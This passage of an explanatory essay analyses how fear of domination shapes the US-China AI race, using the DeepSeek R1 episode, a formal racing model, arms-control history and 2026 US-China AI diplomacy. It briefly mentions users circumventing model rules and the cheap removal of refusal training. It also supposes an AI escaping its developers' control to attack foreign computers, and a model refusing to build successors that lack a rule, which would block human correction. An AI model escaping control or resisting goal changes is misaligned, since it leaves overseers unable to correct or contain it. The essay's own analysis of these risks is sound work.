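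Governments that depend on American chips or software can hedge by joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in China and does not include the United States. Joining gives them a second possible supplier and gives American suppliers more reason to treat them well. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the organization. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), the Trump administration began to respond on 2 September, when ministers from the G20 group of large economies, including China, backed a statement on encouraging innovation.

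How far a country can hedge between the leading AI powers depends on what those powers think they are trying to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory from an economic one. A power preparing for a war fought with AI will keep its best systems away from neutral countries in case the systems leak to the enemy, while one that wants customers will sell to nearly everyone. Neutral countries were therefore better off when Trump's advisers defined winning as selling American technology than they would be if Washington adopted Aschenbrenner's military view of the race.

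**Some governments press for common rules.** On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

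Weaker states have an obvious reason to like rules, which restrain the strong more than the weak. But Burnham's stated worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and a British prime minister could fear that even if the United States and China were both friendly. Proposing a compact also requires little sacrifice, so it will be better evidence of how much Britain fears AI if the country later gives something up to get one.

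None of these governments started a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Japan and South Korea similarly relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons. Governments seem to race out of fear only when they think they could win.

### DeepSeek as a test

If fear of domination drives the United States, its AI effort should have risen after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a free model that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model and had apparently cost far less to build. Many Americans had thought China was well behind, so the release made the threat look much larger to them.

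American officials sounded more worried after DeepSeek released R1. Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. Sacks said R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. But Trump had revoked that order on the day R1 came out, as he had promised during his campaign, so R1 can't have been the reason. He signed the order that led to *Winning the Race* on 23 January, several days before R1 caused a panic on the stock market. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and must have begun arranging it before R1 came out.

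Company spending is no clearer. Microsoft had already announced on 3 January that it planned to spend $80 billion on data centres. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in early February, but their spending was already growing fast, and they said customers wanted more AI than they could supply. Investors at first drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, that cheaper models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

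Export controls are a better test, because the government decides on them directly and they don't depend on customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with Biden's rules, as the prediction would lead us to expect. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump announced that China could buy the much more powerful H200, even though DeepSeek was still operating. If R1 did frighten the administration into trying harder to hold China back, that effort lasted about three months, from April to July.

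The other cases fit the prediction to varying degrees:

| Government | What made the threat look larger | What it did next | Did effort rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States under Biden | Growing belief in 2021 and 2022 that China might reach AGI first | Restricted chip sales | Yes, mainly to slow China |
| United States under Trump | DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 | Continued existing plans, briefly tightened chip controls, then sold better chips | Hardly |
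| China | American chip controls from 2022 | Sped up its own chip production | Yes, for independence from American chips |
| European Union | American and Chinese progress since early 2025 | Raised its plans from four gigafactories to seven | Yes, on a small scale |
| Britain | Concern in 2026 that AI might soon improve itself | Proposed common rules | Yes, but in diplomacy |

China's response to the chip controls fits best, because the threat came from a specific foreign decision and China's effort visibly grew afterwards. But China was trying to do without American chips, which is far from trying to dominate the United States. The European figures are weaker evidence, because a government that wanted only jobs and tax revenue might have made the same plans.

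DeepSeek is also an imperfect test. Trump took office on the day R1 came out, so we can't compare his second administration's policies before and after the release. A defender of the theory could also argue that Washington was already so determined to win that one more Chinese model made little difference, although that is hard to reconcile with the chip sales. R1 also only narrowed the American lead. A Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones would be a much better test, but no Chinese company had released one as of December 2026.

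## How fear of domination affects AI safety and agreements, and what can reduce it

Fear of a rival can make AI more dangerous even if it never leads to sabotage or war, because a developer in a hurry may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c + (1 − s), wins, so less safety means a higher score. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

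A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state that cares only about its survival sees a rival's success this second way.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the follower could win by being somewhat less careful. So the leader cuts its safety until the follower no longer gains by trying to overtake it. This happens when the leader's safety is D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

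With a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win only by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a working AI and a payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a working AI, which the follower values at 0.5, so its payoff is also 0.3 and it has no reason to race. If the leader had chosen complete safety, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.7, and its payoff would have been about 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would get by losing.

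When e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster increases from 40% to 70%, even though the technology is the same and nobody has become more reckless by temperament.

| Leader's safety | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Lead of 0.3** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Lead of 0.6** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but only the follower's e matters in this calculation. A leader can therefore be more careful if its rival is less afraid of losing to it. The model also supports Anthropic's view that a long lead is good for safety, but only if gaining the lead doesn't frighten the rival too much. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 but the follower's e rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

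### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

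When e is 1, two ignorant teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that cut its safety by another 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut would only add risk. At 0.5, the gain and the loss cancel out.

Teams that can see each other's capability no longer have this reason for caution. If they are almost level, a tiny cut in safety can win the race, so each undercuts the other until little safety is left. The capability gap between two teams averages a third, which gives an average safety level of a third and a 67% chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability will take large risks if it is weak, in case its rival is weak too.

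Adding teams usually makes matters worse. With five teams that know everything and an e of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

The model's most important limit for the theory about fear is that enmity measures only the difference between winning and losing, so a company that badly wants the profits will have high enmity without being afraid of anybody. The model shows that high stakes make developers less careful, whatever the reason for the stakes. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and that precautions always slow them down, although customers may prefer an AI that works reliably. The teams in the model can't talk to, inspect or make deals with each other.

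Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which rivals need to reach any agreement, so AI companies and governments should not simply keep more secrets. The most useful information for an agreement is whether the other side is obeying it. But an inspector who checks this will often also learn exactly how far ahead or behind that side is, which is the most dangerous information to reveal.

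### Inspections and secrets

A frightened government has reason to demand thorough inspections of its rival and to resist them at home. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they help an enemy attack it, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

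Iraq had good reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American spies used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which were among the targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. Saddam was correct that some of the inspectors were spying, though he also had other reasons for obstructing them.

The problem is probably worse with AI, because someone with enough access to a trained model could copy it, whereas a visitor to a missile base cannot take a missile. An inspector who learned how a company trained its model could also help a competitor build one.

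Patell and Guest explain that an inspected country would have to prove both that the AI systems its rivals know about are harmless to them and that it has no powerful systems they don't know about. Proving that the known systems are harmless is difficult because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests, so the country would also have to show that nobody had changed the model after the inspection. Proving that there are no hidden systems might require tracking most of the country's computing power.

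Engineers have proposed building some of these checks into AI chips, so that inspectors could confirm a chip was within a limit without learning what it was computing. This would help a lot if it worked, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mostly on satellite images, data on chip sales and electricity use, and site visits. These may be good enough to verify a ban on the largest projects, as Katzke and Futerman hope, but they are less likely to show whether a company is improving its AI faster than an agreement allows.

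Even perfect inspections would not preserve an agreement if one side found the terms unbearable. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty suited Japan in some ways, because the United States could have outbuilt it by a much wider margin and promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. But many Japanese naval officers resented the lower number. In 1934 Japan announced it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

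India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty would have put it permanently below the five recognised nuclear powers. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device.

The side that is behind in AI has even more to fear from staying behind permanently if the leader could use its position to rule everyone else.

### How Gorbachev reassured the West

In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded most Western leaders that the Soviet Union had become much less dangerous. His first attempts did not work very well. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing.

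Gorbachev later gave up more. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with the army's river-crossing units there. An army needs those units mainly to advance, so withdrawing them was the kind of visibly defensive change that Jervis thought could ease a security dilemma. The next year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

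In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses these events to explain how reassurance works. A gesture builds trust if a security seeker would make it and an expansionist would not. It has to be large enough to put off an expansionist, but small enough that a security seeker could survive if the other side took advantage of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that better relations with the West are worth 10 to a security seeker and 5 to an expansionist, who would use the calm to prepare an attack. Giving up thousands of tanks would set the security seeker back by 3, because it becomes slightly less safe, and the expansionist by 8, because it needs the tanks for its plans. The security seeker would gain 7 overall by cutting, while the expansionist would lose 3. A Western government that sees the tanks go can therefore infer that it is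 probably dealing with a security seeker. It would learn nothing from a speech about peace, because either type could give one without losing anything.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give Gorbachev's motives less credit. They emphasise that the struggling Soviet economy could no longer support such a large army and empire. A military cut is a weaker sign of good intentions when the country badly needs the money it saves. But Gorbachev's cuts also made a surprise attack on Western Europe much harder, so his neighbours could feel safer whatever they thought of his motives.

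Reassurance also took time. In January 1989, about six weeks after Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations, the new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over. By September 1991 the two sides trusted each other much more. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. They did this without a treaty or inspections.

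The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev, and Western governments began to understand its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in October 1989. So a government can sincerely reduce one threat while hiding another, which is a bad sign for AI because AI is easier to hide than tanks.

China's leaders may draw a different lesson from the episode, that reassuring rivals is dangerous. Gorbachev did so, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. The Chinese Communist Party has studied that collapse closely as an example of what to avoid.

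### Showing restraint with AI

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals in a similar way, by convincing them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival even if it could. They expect some Americans to object that this would be a concession to adversaries. They answer that the United States would benefit too, because a rival that felt safer would be less likely to start a preventive war.

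This is harder than reducing the number of tanks, partly because a penalty that looks serious today could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Countries' intentions may also change, especially once domination is possible.

Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when a country bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behaviour. The table gives one possible measure for each type.

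| Signal | When the country pays | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A law that makes the president consult Congress before a first strike | A short attack without soldiers might fall outside the law |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | AI developers would want much of this research anyway |
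| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research and regular audits every year | An aggressive country would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | AI chips kept in another country, which could seize or destroy them | The chips may be worth little compared with domination |

Sunk costs and instalment costs fail as signals for the same reason. Gorbachev's cuts were informative because an expansionist would have had less to gain from Western trust than a security seeker did. If AI could give a decisive strategic advantage, the expansionist would have more to gain from looking harmless, because it could go on to rule everyone if nobody attacked before it finished its AI. If we raise the expansionist's gain in the earlier example from 5 to 100, a cost of 8 no longer deters it from sending the signal.

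Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking a promise is larger than the gain. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 from dominating its rivals. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 20, it will break the promise and come out 30 ahead. If the penalty is 60, it will keep the promise, and its rivals will be safe. They still can't infer its motives from the promise, because aggressive and peaceful governments would both make and keep it.

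A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seems to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which would hardly matter to a country that no longer needed their help.

Laws can add to the penalty, but they would need careful drafting. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war, which covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might not be covered, because it could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

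Holding U.S. chips abroad as a deterrent doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, because the United States would lose the chips if it attacked. It could still use them remotely, so they could stay abroad indefinitely. If the holder had to return them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but the country holding them could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else.

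The changing balance of power is still a problem, since AI could make the loss of any number of chips seem minor. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government that wanted to rule the world seems very unlikely to change its mind to avoid losing artefacts.

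One proposal for dealing with changing intentions is to appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep up regular diplomacy, so that rivals get fresh evidence about what American leaders want. These steps take little effort and are worth taking. But an official who was restrained when the United States had strong rivals might behave differently when it had none, and the next president could replace that official.

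### Giving up the ability to dominate

A country could also try to make itself unable to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". If rivals were sure that the guarantee worked, they would not need to trust the country's present or future motives.

One version is the "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. It is a weapon with a lock that lets it fire only after it detects an attack. The country that owned it would have to put most of its arsenal under such locks, and show its rivals that it could not remove them and was not secretly building ordinary weapons. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an attack, and each side would have a reason to propose a test that it privately knew how to fool.

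A simpler rule might be harder to fool. Patell and Guest mention a missile that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate either, so a country that relied on it would lose its nuclear deterrent. Such a rule might be more useful for new kinds of weapons that no country yet depends on for its safety.

The guarantee could also be built into the AI. Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and they could add a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty. At present, this would be more a sign of goodwill than a guarantee, because users often find ways to make models break their rules. A model that follows the rule might also invent something harmless in itself that its owner could turn into a weapon.

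The guarantee would have to survive from one generation of AI to the next, since today's models help build their successors. A model could in principle refuse to help build any system without the rule. But then people might be unable to correct a mistake in the rule, or to remove a worse rule that somebody had secretly added. AI safety researchers generally want people to be able to change an AI's goals, and this guarantee would work by preventing that.

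Automatic punishment has at least one precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used this process in 2025, over the objections of Russia and China. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing the sanctions, while a similar mechanism for AI would have to punish the strongest country in the world.

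Patell and Guest propose combining several of these measures, since they do not expect any one to be enough. They also warn that some could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon published rules for using AI-designed superweapons, foreign governments might conclude that it would soon have them. The United States has adopted few of these measures so far, and in its official plan it promises "global dominance" in AI, so Chinese officials who fear American domination have little to reassure them.

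### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, which is the easiest form of reassurance to offer. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. Each government promised to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange in or before November.

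The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue but described its subject differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters only if someone later needs to know whether the dialogue covers superintelligence in the usual sense.

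Xi and Trump also emphasised different things. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's summary of their talks, according to which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

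On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the countries' dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

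The channel for incidents could be useful even if the two governments remain hostile. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, that country's government might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Schelling's work on false alarms suggests that such explanations matter because a warning system is most dangerous when nobody can check what set it off.

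But a hotline works only if the other side answers and believes the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel's rules are also vague. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its AI was.

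Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

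The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that humans should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions only the general aim of human control, so it is unclear whether China thinks it has made a new commitment.

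Such a promise would be hard to inspect, because a weapon may look the same whether a person or a program gives the order. Both sides would also give up little by making it, since few generals want to hand major decisions to a machine. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

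The United States had also tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, including limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and warm speeches, but no settlement of the disputes over chips and export controls. If Chinese leaders judge the United States by what it will make sacrifices for, the events of November probably worried them more than they reassured them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

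### Slowing down together

A more ambitious agreement would slow AI development in both countries. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using the threat of trade restrictions to secure one. The threat could enforce an agreement that neither side would otherwise keep.

In the worked example from Abraham and colleagues' model, where the shared harm from speeding up was 10, a country got 60 if both were careful and 70 if it alone accelerated, so each had a reason to cheat. If a country also lost more than 10 in trade by accelerating, it would do better to stay careful as long as its rival did, and if it lost more than 20, it would do better to stay careful even if its rival accelerated.

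The United States and China do so much trade that each can badly hurt the other by restricting that trade. In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China restricted exports of the rare earths that American factories need. Both then backed down, and they have extended their truce until 10 January 2027. This shows that neither wants to carry out such threats for long, so a government tempted to cheat on an AI agreement might expect to get away with it.

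Trade threats can also make the fear worse. A threat to cut off other goods would give China a reason to depend less on them, as American chip controls did with chips, so the threat would weaken a little with each use. Such threats would probably do less harm if both countries wrote the same penalties into the agreement in advance, so that neither could treat them as a new attack.

If coming first meant a permanent decisive advantage, hardly any loss of trade could outweigh it. The trade penalty would matter more if the advantage were large but temporary, or if both governments already thought a race would be very dangerous and needed only a little more reason to hold back.

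Opponents say that a slowdown would give away the American lead. This is clearly true if only the United States slows down, and Amodei's proposal to deny China chips is meant to deal with that case. If both slow down, the result depends on what exactly they agree to. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead when both countries work at full speed:

| Agreement | What happens to the American lead |
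|---|---|
| Both work at half speed | It stays the same, and China needs a year to reach the present American level |
| Both stop at the same fixed level | It disappears once China reaches that level |
| Both promise half speed, but China secretly works at full speed | It disappears after a year |

The danger of China cheating depends on how quickly the United States would find out. If inspectors caught China after three months, the United States would have lost a month and a half of its six-month lead and could speed up again. If they needed a year, it would have lost the whole lead. Better inspections, even imperfect ones, could therefore make the opponents' objection much weaker.

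The objection is harder to answer when both sides are honest. An American government that fears China will prefer equal cuts in speed, because they preserve its lead. That lead gives China a reason to reject them, just as Japan came to reject its battleship ratio. China would find a fixed limit for everyone easier to accept, but the United States would then have to let China catch up.

A fixed limit would also leave both countries level if the agreement later collapsed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equal give up all safety precautions, so a race that started from there would be as unsafe as the model allows. A slowdown with equal cuts in speed would be less dangerous if it collapsed, because the leader would still have some room to be careful. But it would be more likely to collapse, because it would do less to remove the follower's fear.
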